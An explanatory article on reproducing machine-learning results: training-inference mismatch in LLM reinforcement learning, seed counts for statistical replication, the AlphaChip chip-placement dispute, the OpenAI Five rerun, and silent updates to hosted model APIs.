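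*LODESTAR* (2026) includes a rare comparison between changing the seed and rerunning the same one. It describes a question-answering system that uses reinforcement learning to train a component that alters the prompts of a fixed language model. Changing the seed for the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.0054 in the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rerunning one of those seeds changed the score by 0.0010. The seed fixed only the training data, so the rerun sampled new rollouts, and the change reflects differences in both sampling and rounding. The method's advantage over its baseline was 0.0191, well above both figures.

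Language models probably vary less between runs because they start with far more ability. The HalfCheetah policy began with random weights and had to discover how to run. The *MLToolBench* runs all began from the same checkpoint, which had already learned to do such tasks through supervised training, and made only 100 updates. A run is less likely to end without finding good behaviour if the policy starts with it.

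Three runs are weak evidence about rare failures, though. If 30 percent of runs failed, as on the pendulum task, three runs would all succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Longer training of language models sometimes fails, often after hundreds of steps of steady improvement.

### Two programs with the same weights

Many of these collapses involve training-inference mismatch, a difference between the token probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training. Generation produces one token at a time for a changing batch of requests, while training processes whole responses at once and calculates gradients. Laboratories usually run a separate program for each job, such as vLLM for generation and Megatron for training. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same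 token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the generating program but a colon and line break in the training program.

The gap matters because of how the update works. On-policy training means that a policy learns from data it generated itself. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain the problem with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules. In practice, its update is

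θ ← θ + η · E_{a ~ π_gen} [ R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, a for a generated token and R(a) for its reward. The gradient term, ∇ log π_train(a), is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The learning rate η sets the step size, and E is an average over the tokens that the generating program produces. In theory, π_gen and π_train are the same policy. If they differ, the training uses data from another policy, which makes it unintentionally off-policy.

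The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities:

ρ(a) = π_train(a) / π_gen(a)

Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.12. In 1,000 samples, the token appears about 100 times, although the trainer's policy would have produced it about 120 times. Each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the training probability to the generating probability, which is 1.2, so the 100 appearances count as 120.

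Without the correction, the errors add up in one direction on average, because the generator samples more often the tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the trainer does. For example, if the generator gives two tokens probabilities of 52 and 48 percent while the trainer gives both 50 percent, the logarithm of ρ averages −0.0008. Over a response made up of 10,000 such choices, the average total is −8, so a typical response is about 3,000 times less likely under the trainer than under the generator. Real responses contain many near-certain tokens, which add almost nothing to the total.

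Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured the gap while training a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the typical gap was 65 to 96 percent as large as the typical change from one training step. Many algorithms measure how far each token's probability has moved and limit the change, and the gap adds an error of this size to that measurement.

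A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. This worsens the mismatch between training and inference because a small numerical difference can change which experts process a token. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that most differences in such models were small but a few were extremely large, and that differences in expert selection were a major reason.

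Anyone trying to reproduce a result therefore has to match the versions of both programs and the way each divides its work between GPUs. If one laboratory's run collapses and another's doesn't, they may have used the same algorithm with different software.

### What happens without the mismatch

A collapse can also come from a bad reward or poorly chosen settings, so finding mismatch in the same run is not enough to show that it caused the collapse. Researchers built VeXact as a zero-mismatch reference, a generating program that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. It uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels. They then trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, keeping the rest of the setup the same.

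With Qwen3-30B-A3B and REINFORCE, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME'24 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME'24 score of 0.534.

The researchers also tested GRPO, a popular algorithm that takes several update steps on each batch and limits how far a token's probability can move from its old value. The trainer can recompute the old value or use the one the generating program recorded. Neither choice prevented failure in a model with 1.7 billion weights. With recomputed values, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With recorded values, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93. The researchers reached the same conclusion with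 two more seeds.

Using recorded values fails because the trainer still computes the gradient from its own probabilities, so an update that is correct under those probabilities may not have the intended effect on the generator. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 percent of the tokens became more likely when the reward should have made them less likely, or the reverse, compared with none when using VeXact.

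These comparisons are strong evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. They don't show that it causes most collapses, and the experiments covered mainly mathematics.

VeXact also served as a standard for testing corrections that need less compute. Using the exact ratio ρ is unbiased but unstable. If the generator gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.2, that token gets a weight of 200 and can dominate the whole update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the upper bound on the update's error was more than 20 times higher with exact correction than with none. Most systems therefore cap ρ at a fixed number C, which keeps single tokens from dominating but makes the correction incomplete. The version that came closest to VeXact capped the ratio for each token and discarded whole responses whose accumulated mismatch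 was too large.

A fixed cap affects some tokens more than others. Yu and colleagues show that

ρ = p + (1 − p) · D

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and D is the trainer's odds divided by the generator's odds. If D is 2, the ratio is 1.5 for a token with a probability of 50 percent but only 1.01 for one at 99 percent. The same disagreement is therefore much more likely to reach the cap when the model is uncertain. Their method limits D instead, which gives each token its own cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a chosen constant. On three mixture-of-experts models, it had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections they tested.

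### Making both programs agree exactly

Zhang, Ding and colleagues remove the mismatch from systems that spread a model over several GPUs. If one GPU adds four numbers in sequence, it computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If two GPUs each add a pair and then combine the results, they compute (a + b) + (c + d), which may round differently. The researchers make both arrangements follow the second pattern, a fixed tree of pairs, so the number of GPUs no longer affects the result.

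A test on Qwen3-8B used 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, all with the same seed. For problems from AIME'24, ordinary software gave 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels alone gave about 8. Adding the tree reduced this to one. In a training run on school-level mathematics, a small model reached 73 percent accuracy with the tree, compared with 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60 percent with ordinary software. But generation took 22 to 63 percent longer with the tree.

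The slowdown can be much larger in a full training system. Zhu and colleagues found that forcing both programs to add in the same order could cut training throughput by up to 91 percent, partly because it meant switching off features that make the programs fast. Some of those features are incompatible with a shared order. For example, the training program may divide a long response between GPUs according to its final length, which isn't known until the generating program finishes.

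The Unimatch system makes the order in which GPUs add numbers irrelevant. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so the GPUs only have to collect them, not add them. Elsewhere, the software converts partial sums to integers before adding them. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition, but multiplying by 10,000 gives 16, 27 and 10,000, which add up to 10,043 in any order. The difficulty is choosing a multiplier that preserves enough digits without making the integers too large.

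Training steps with Unimatch took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified software. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 300 steps, the run with unmodified software peaked near step 220, and then its accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent. A run with a capped ratio also collapsed, while the Unimatch run improved throughout. One run of each kind would be weak evidence on its own, but the VeXact experiments independently found the same pattern.

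Systems in which generation and training agree bit for bit within a run remove a cause of failure and one obstacle to exact replication, but they don't guarantee that the whole run can be repeated bit for bit. A new seed still produces different rollouts, and even with the same seed, the gradient calculation and the order in which data arrive must be repeatable.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

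Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Precision* (2026) that the instability is mainly an optimisation problem and that researchers have put too much weight on numerical precision. In their experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, mismatch grew along with gradient noise, and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. If the mismatch were just background noise from rounding, it should have stayed about the same throughout training. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth without changing the software, the mismatch stayed low and accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

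Using a low learning rate from the start would waste time while training is still going well. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore use the length of the model's responses as a warning sign. It jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error that mismatch adds to the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length can multiply this upper limit by nine. Their method halves the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This kept training stable for models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

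The two explanations are compatible. Training stayed stable both in the VeXact runs, which removed the mismatch without lowering the learning rate, and in the runs that lowered the learning rate but kept the mismatched software. A collapse in these experiments seems to need both the mismatch and a high learning rate: the mismatch distorts an update, a large step moves the weights somewhere worse, and the mismatch grows. Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since the one-sided part of the gap was 7 to 10 percent of the average mismatch during normal training but 51 percent when the collapse began.

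The subtitle of *Beyond Precision*, "Simple LR Scheduling Fixes It", is therefore too strong. A lower learning rate can prevent the collapse, but the two programs' outputs still differ, and a laboratory with different software or a different number of GPUs will still compute different updates.

Results also vary for the most common correction, which caps the ratio for each token. It prevented a collapse in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhu and colleagues'. The two experiments used different models, algorithms and software, so the results don't contradict each other, but a third laboratory can't predict from either one alone whether the correction will work for its model.

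## How can a reinforcement learning result be confirmed without exact repetition?

Researchers can confirm a reinforcement learning result by statistical replication. They train each method several times with new random seeds and check whether the same method still performs best. Results can vary so much between runs that one run per method is rarely enough. The number of runs needed depends on this variation and on how small a gain the researchers want to detect. Some systems are too expensive to train even twice, and where researchers can afford only one more run, they have to combine it with other evidence.

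### How many runs are enough?

Suppose repeated runs of method A have scores with a standard deviation of σ, and so do repeated runs of method B. If a team trains each method n times, each average has a variance of σ²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the gap between them has a standard error of

SE = σ · √(2/n)

The team wants to avoid two mistakes:

- **Announcing a gain that isn't there.** If A and B are equally good, the measured gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other only 5 percent of the time. A test at the 5 percent significance level therefore announces a difference only above that threshold.
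- **Missing a real gain.** If B is truly better by δ, the measured gap varies around δ. It clears the threshold 80 percent of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. This 80 percent is the test's power.

Together, these conditions require δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE. Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

With σ = 5 points, the results are:

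| True gain to detect | Runs per method | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

For a two-point gain, the rounded constants give exactly 98 runs, but using more decimals gives 98.1, which rounds up to 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs because δ is squared.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the same three figures. The book describes training language models on one or a few GPUs, where Verma measured a spread of about five points between runs. Verma then applied the calculation to the project's earlier findings and withdrew one, a single-seed claim that a compressed 4-bit model matched the quality of the 16-bit version.

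The formula also gives the smallest gain that a given number of runs can reliably detect. With σ = 5, that is about 20 points for one run per method, 11 points for three runs and 9 points for five.

Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they do find. With one run per method, the gap must exceed 13.9 points to pass the test. If B's real advantage is five points, any single pair of runs that passes in B's favour shows a gain at least 2.8 times the real one. Someone who plans a replication around the published gain will use too few runs and may wrongly conclude that B has no advantage.

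A failed replication can be just as uninformative. Suppose a second team trains each method five times and finds B ahead by two points. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 8. The interval includes both zero and the original five-point lead, so the second team has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim.

### Where the spread comes from

The formula assumes that σ is known, but a team usually has to estimate it from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. They had spent weeks interpreting those effects and built five more datasets in response.

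These three supervised training runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but three runs are very weak evidence about σ for any kind of training. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for σ is about 2.3 to 28 points. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ squared, so it is more than 100 times as large at the top of that interval as at the bottom.

The scores may not follow a bell curve either. Two of the Greek runs had similar scores and one scored far lower, and 30 percent of the pendulum policies failed. When some runs fail outright, a team should report the share that failed as well as the average.

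A team can also need fewer runs by reducing the spread. Part of σ comes from training and part from testing each finished model with random sampling. If the team tests every model k times and averages the scores,

σ² = σ_train² + σ_test² / k

Suppose σ_train is 3 points and σ_test is 4, so that σ is 5 when each model is tested once. With 16 tests per model, σ falls to 3.2, and detecting a five-point gain requires 7 training runs per method instead of 16. Testing usually takes far less compute than training, but more tests cannot reduce σ below the 3 points that come from training.

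Verma warns against using the wrong spread in the formula. Neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the uncertainty from having few test questions measures how much a new training run would differ.

Running more seeds also can't correct an error that every run shares. The bugs that Limozin and colleagues found lowered the supervised baseline with every seed, so running another hundred would only have given a more precise estimate of the same false gap.

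### A hundred runs of five game-playing algorithms

Much of the current advice on reporting reinforcement learning experiments comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm gets two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then usually report the median across the games. Most papers had used three or five runs.

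Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs from the 100 to see what a researcher with only a few runs might have concluded. The medians varied so much that published comparisons could be wrong. For example, an algorithm called DER was probably better than one called OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher.

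The median was also biased, meaning it was wrong on average. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs. SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ, was 0.08, so the number of runs alone could account for more than a third of that lead.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on this benchmark require closer to 50 to 100 runs, though many researchers had believed 20 or 30 were enough. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, SPR, could differ by 20 percent. Few laboratories can do so many runs, because on the full Atari benchmark, five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

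They therefore looked for ways to learn more from three to ten runs. One is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Take these eight scores:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 12

The mean is 1.9, almost entirely because of one game. The median is 0.4 and depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean, which is the average of the four middle scores, is 0.5. It uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next.

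To show the remaining uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap interval. If a team has five runs, a computer does the following:

1. For each game, it draws five scores at random from that game's five scores, allowing repeats.
2. It computes the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. It repeats both steps thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

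This works with few runs because the chance variation in different games partly cancels out. But with only three runs, the intervals were too narrow. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two algorithms perform equally well, so a team comparing A with B should compute an interval for the difference.

The interquartile mean can hide failures. If an algorithm fails in 20 percent of its runs on every game, those failures may all fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean drops. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also plotting the share of runs that score above each possible level, which keeps the failures visible.

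Their study also found an error that more runs would not fix. Most papers reported the score at the end of training, but the paper introducing an algorithm called CURL reported the best score reached during training. When DER was measured the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. Anyone replicating a comparison therefore has to measure both methods in the same way, and can't simply copy the older method's score from its paper.

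### Gains that shrink in language models

Hochlehnert and colleagues made this kind of equal comparison for language models trained for mathematical reasoning. They tested each model ten times on small tests such as AIME'24, using the same software and hardware and the best settings for each model. Many of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model that averaged 28.7 percent on AIME'24.

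Open-RS's developers had reported that further reinforcement learning produced gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests. In the uniform comparison, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME'24, so none was clearly better than the starting model. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 percent on AIME'24 and 30.3 percent on the following year's test, AIME'25, where the starting model scored 22.3 percent. It was the only model trained from this starting point that showed a robust gain across the tests.

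Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without earlier training in reasoning. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3 to 79.4 percent, although the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Some gains did not carry over to new questions. The LIMR model scored 30.7 percent on AIME'24, up from 20.7 for its starting model, but on AIME'25 it scored 7.8 percent and the starting model scored 8.7.

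These results concern particular sets of weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed the seed used for testing, but each published model came from a single training run. They showed that DeepScaleR's weights are better than those it started from. Finding out whether its training method would produce such weights again requires new training runs.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, repeating the training with three seeds for each of two rewards. One reward counted only correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when the model's written reasoning affected its decision. On a measure of decision quality from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.536 and the two trained models scored 0.520 and 0.549. These differences were all within the variation between runs, so the results can't be used to rank the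 models.

The same experiment shows how a very small p-value can mislead. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent cut it off halfway or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. If the content matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting does. It did in five of the six trained models, by 4.6 to 11 percentage points. In the sixth, which was trained only for correct decisions, cutting changed more decisions than filler did, by 7 points.

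All six differences were statistically significant, including the reversed one (p = 0.0015). Each test compared hundreds of conversations within one trained model, so it showed that the effect was real for that model, but not what the reward would do in another run. For a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of training runs, which was three for each reward.

### OpenAI Five and its second run

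In April 2019, the AI system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers changed the system during ten months of training. They enlarged the network, gave it new information about the game and adapted it to new versions of Dota 2. Restarting after each change would have taken too long, so they used a method they called surgery. They transferred the trained weights into the changed program, preserving the policy's behaviour as far as possible, and then continued training. They did this more than 20 times.

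Nobody could repeat that run by starting one program with one seed, because no single program had produced the policy. The policy's skill might also have depended on the particular sequence of changes, or old decisions might have been holding it back.

In an experiment called Rerun, OpenAI kept the final program and settings of OpenAI Five fixed and trained a new policy from random weights. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original computing. The finished policy won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

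Rerun confirmed that the final program could reach that level of play without the ten-month history or surgery. It also suggests that the long history had made training less efficient. A bit-for-bit repetition of the original run would not have shown either.

Rerun left other questions open. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so it doesn't show how reliably the program works. Measuring how much results vary between runs would have taken a great deal of computing, since 16 runs of Rerun's size would have used about three times as much as the original project. The two-month figure also leaves out the time spent finding the final design, which came from the first run. OpenAI used the same software for both runs, so Rerun was not an independent check on that software. The win rate was against OpenAI Five, so it is only indirect evidence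 of how the new policy would do against human champions.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Outsiders can't always attempt even one complete rerun, because the original may depend on private data and expensive computing. Chip designers have been divided over one such case since 2021, when Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They reported that a reinforcement learning method from Google took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on all key measures.

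The task is to position a chip's large components, called macros, such as blocks of memory. The policy places the macros one at a time, and other software then positions the groups of small components around them. The reward depends on a quick estimate called the proxy cost, which combines wiring length, component density, and congestion along the wiring routes. Engineers learn the chip's actual speed and power use only after much slower software has completed the design.

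Google released code in January 2022, but most of the chips in the paper were its own TPUs, whose designs are secret. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the missing parts of the code and tested the method on other designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that human experts and simulated annealing generally did better. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, makes random changes to a layout, keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

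Markov (2023), a chip design specialist, combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google. Markov concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the research had substantially undermined the *Nature* paper's integrity.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group had not run their method:

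- **Pre-training.** The original policy practised for 48 hours on 20 other chip blocks before it saw the test blocks. The San Diego policy started from nothing each time. On one open-source processor, a policy without practice needed 48 hours to approach what a practised one achieved in 6.
- **Computing.** The San Diego group used 26 processes to collect experience and 8 GPUs, compared with 512 processes and 16 GPUs in the original.
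- **Length of training.** On the four designs with published training curves, training stopped before the policy had finished learning.
- **Choice of chips.** The test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's used less than 7.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that Markov hadn't disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study, and that he worked for a company that sells competing software. A Google committee had refused to release that study because its experiments didn't support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues, in turn, were defending their own paper and their employer's product.

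The objection about pre-training was strong, because skipping that step removes the ability the method is supposed to add. But the San Diego group had reasons for skipping it. Google released its code without pre-training scripts and stated in the documentation that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues answer that no special script was necessary, because pre-training just means running the method on several examples.

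*Nature* opened an investigation and in September 2023 attached a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question. The researcher who had written an accompanying commentary retracted it. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor had told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which announced the addendum, also named the method AlphaChip and released the weights of a pre-trained policy, so outsiders could test the method with pre-training included.

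### What the second reimplementation found

A journal accepted the San Diego group's peer-reviewed follow-up, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained weights, raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 GPUs, citing advice from Google's own researchers that this was enough. To check their setup, they trained on the one 7-nanometre design that Google had made public and got a cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 of Google's published reference run.

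The main comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip, with or without pre-training, had the lowest in the other three. On the larger designs, human experts generally beat the pre-trained policy on the final measures of chip quality. For one large design, AlphaChip took 64 hours on 8 GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads.

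Some of the evidence favours Google. On a design with 532 macros, the pre-trained policy succeeded where training from scratch failed, so pre-training did matter, as Goldie and colleagues had argued. (Annealing still did slightly better, with a cost of 0.693 compared with 0.707.) In most of the nine cases, AlphaChip's layouts also beat annealing's on total negative slack, the sum of how late signals arrive on the chip.

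The sample-size formula helps show which of these differences are reliable. On one 7-nanometre design, Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times and ran annealing with ten seeds. AlphaChip's average cost was 0.949 and annealing's was 0.926, each with a standard deviation of 0.010. Detecting a gap that large takes only about three runs per method, so annealing's advantage on this design is very unlikely to be due to chance.

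The timing results are much less certain. In the main comparison, the pre-trained policy beat annealing on the same design by 36 nanoseconds of total slack, but annealing's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 33 nanoseconds. Another pair of runs could easily reverse the order. The repeated runs also didn't include the pre-trained policy, the version Google defends.

Even a reliably lower proxy cost may not mean a better chip. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts with low proxy costs, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 (where 1 is perfect agreement) between proxy cost and final wire length, but only 0.09 between proxy cost and total slack. Goldie and colleagues accept that such estimates are often only weakly related to the real goal. This weakens both the evidence for annealing's advantage and the case for training a policy on proxy cost.

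### Which disagreements could a rerun settle?

| Disputed point | What would settle it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does AlphaChip beat annealing on public designs if it has pre-training and more computing? | Reruns | Annealing had a lower proxy cost in most cases; timing is unclear |
| Does AlphaChip rely on a starting layout made by commercial software? | Reruns | Both sides now find little or no benefit from it |
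| Does training succeed reliably? | Reruns | Two runs with the same seed, design and machine ended differently: one learned and one failed |
| Did AlphaChip beat engineers on Google's TPUs? | Google's private designs, or the original layouts and measurements | Google reports that it did, and has used the layouts in three generations of TPU |
| Did the authors select favourable results? | A log of every run and comparison | Markov alleges it; the authors deny it; *Nature* left the paper standing |
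| Did a second Google team reproduce the results before the code's release? | That team's records | The authors report that it did, first with the original code and then with its own |

Reruns have already resolved the question of whether the starting layout helps AlphaChip. In 2023, the San Diego group found that starting from another program's layout shortened the wiring by up to 10 percent, which suggested that AlphaChip was benefiting from that program's work. Goldie and colleagues removed the starting layout from a test on a TPU block and saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues then repeated their own test with the newer code, longer training and a different version of the chip, and found that the starting layout no longer helped.

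Reruns on public designs can't settle what happened on the TPUs, because AlphaChip could lose to annealing on an open-source processor and still have beaten Google's engineers on Google's chips in 2020. Google's use of the layouts is evidence that they were good enough for an expensive product, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse. The most relevant evidence may be a blind comparison from May 2020, in which Google had engineers rank layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each was made. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The software licences prohibit them from publishing the comparison.

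Secrecy and randomness have limited the critics' work too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the processed designs behind the 2023 results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't regenerate some of the files from that study, because the program that grouped the small components made random choices and had no seed setting, which they have since added. Outside researchers have reproduced the new annealing results, but as of November 2025 the San Diego group knew of no published study by outsiders that reproduced the claims in the *Nature* paper.

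## What happens to a result when the model is updated or withdrawn?

Many researchers use models that run only on a company's servers, so the company decides whether anyone can repeat their work. If the company updates the model, anyone who reruns the experiment is testing a different system, and if it withdraws the model, outsiders can't rerun the experiment at all. An update can also change results more than chance alone would, as it did in Guo's test of AI reviewers.

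### What can change behind one name

Programs reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), by sending a request that includes the model's name. Several components shape the answer, and the provider can change any of them while keeping the name:

| Component | What it does | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each token | Further training can alter any answer |
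| Number format | Sets how many bits store each weight | Fewer bits (quantization) cut costs but shift the probabilities |
| System prompt | Gives the model hidden instructions before the user's text | New instructions can alter tone, content or refusals |
| Safety filters | Screen requests and answers | A stricter filter blocks answers that the model would have given |
| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds them to the prompt | New documents lead to new answers |
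| Routing | Chooses the model or server for each request | The same question can go to a different model |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed. An undisclosed change to a filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same. They also found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default but OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services.

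Some changes are accidents. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic disclosed routing errors that had affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

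### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, is one fixed version of a served model, with an identifier that never points to another version. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to another version. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` moved through ten documented releases in 19 months, so if a paper gives only this name and no dates, readers can't tell which of the ten produced its results.

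A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can be redirected to another model. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later was routing all requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`, even though the name includes a version number. Google announced the change, but an old script would keep running and return answers from the newer model. A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error, which is safer for someone repeating an experiment because they can't mistake a new model's answers for the old one's.

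Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't bring back an old version. If the old version gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent and "no" 45 percent, and the new version reverses them, the answer at temperature zero (greedy decoding) changes from always "yes" to always "no". A fixed seed repeats the random draws, but the software applies them to the new probabilities. Abraham and Bucknall therefore distinguish these controls from reproducible replay, which also requires the provider to keep serving the same snapshot.

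Some providers are also removing sampling controls. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. An old script that sets the temperature to zero may therefore need editing before it will run.

### Models that keep learning

These updates replace one fixed version with another. The weights stay the same between updates, so a researcher who knows the date of an experiment can often work out which version it used.

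A system that learns continually from its users has no set periods during which its weights stay fixed. If it updates them after every thousand conversations, requests sent an hour apart may reach different models, and neither has a name unless the operator saves a checkpoint. To repeat an old answer, the operator needs the weights from that moment. Without them, it has to start from an earlier checkpoint and replay every conversation up to that moment in the original order, with training software that repeats each update bit for bit.

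Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that models are increasingly trained on their own filtered outputs. Users still get a series of fixed versions, rather than a continuously changing model, if the company collects outputs for months and then releases a newly trained model.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often served models change. They monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where one of ten providers serves a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

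These numbers vary from request to request because of rounding, so the researchers compared averages over two consecutive windows of 24 samples, about a day each:

S = (1/n) · Σ_i |ā_i(day 1) − ā_i(day 2)|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and ā_i is the average log probability of token i. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. At S = 1, a token's probability has typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

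The method flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). These models made up most of the sample, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one flagged change in 9.7 years of observation, summed across their endpoints. The other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 years, about ten times the rate. None of the flagged changes were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

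Nobody confirmed the changes independently. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks didn't reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also gives unlikely tokens as much influence on S as likely ones, so a flagged change may have little effect on ordinary answers.

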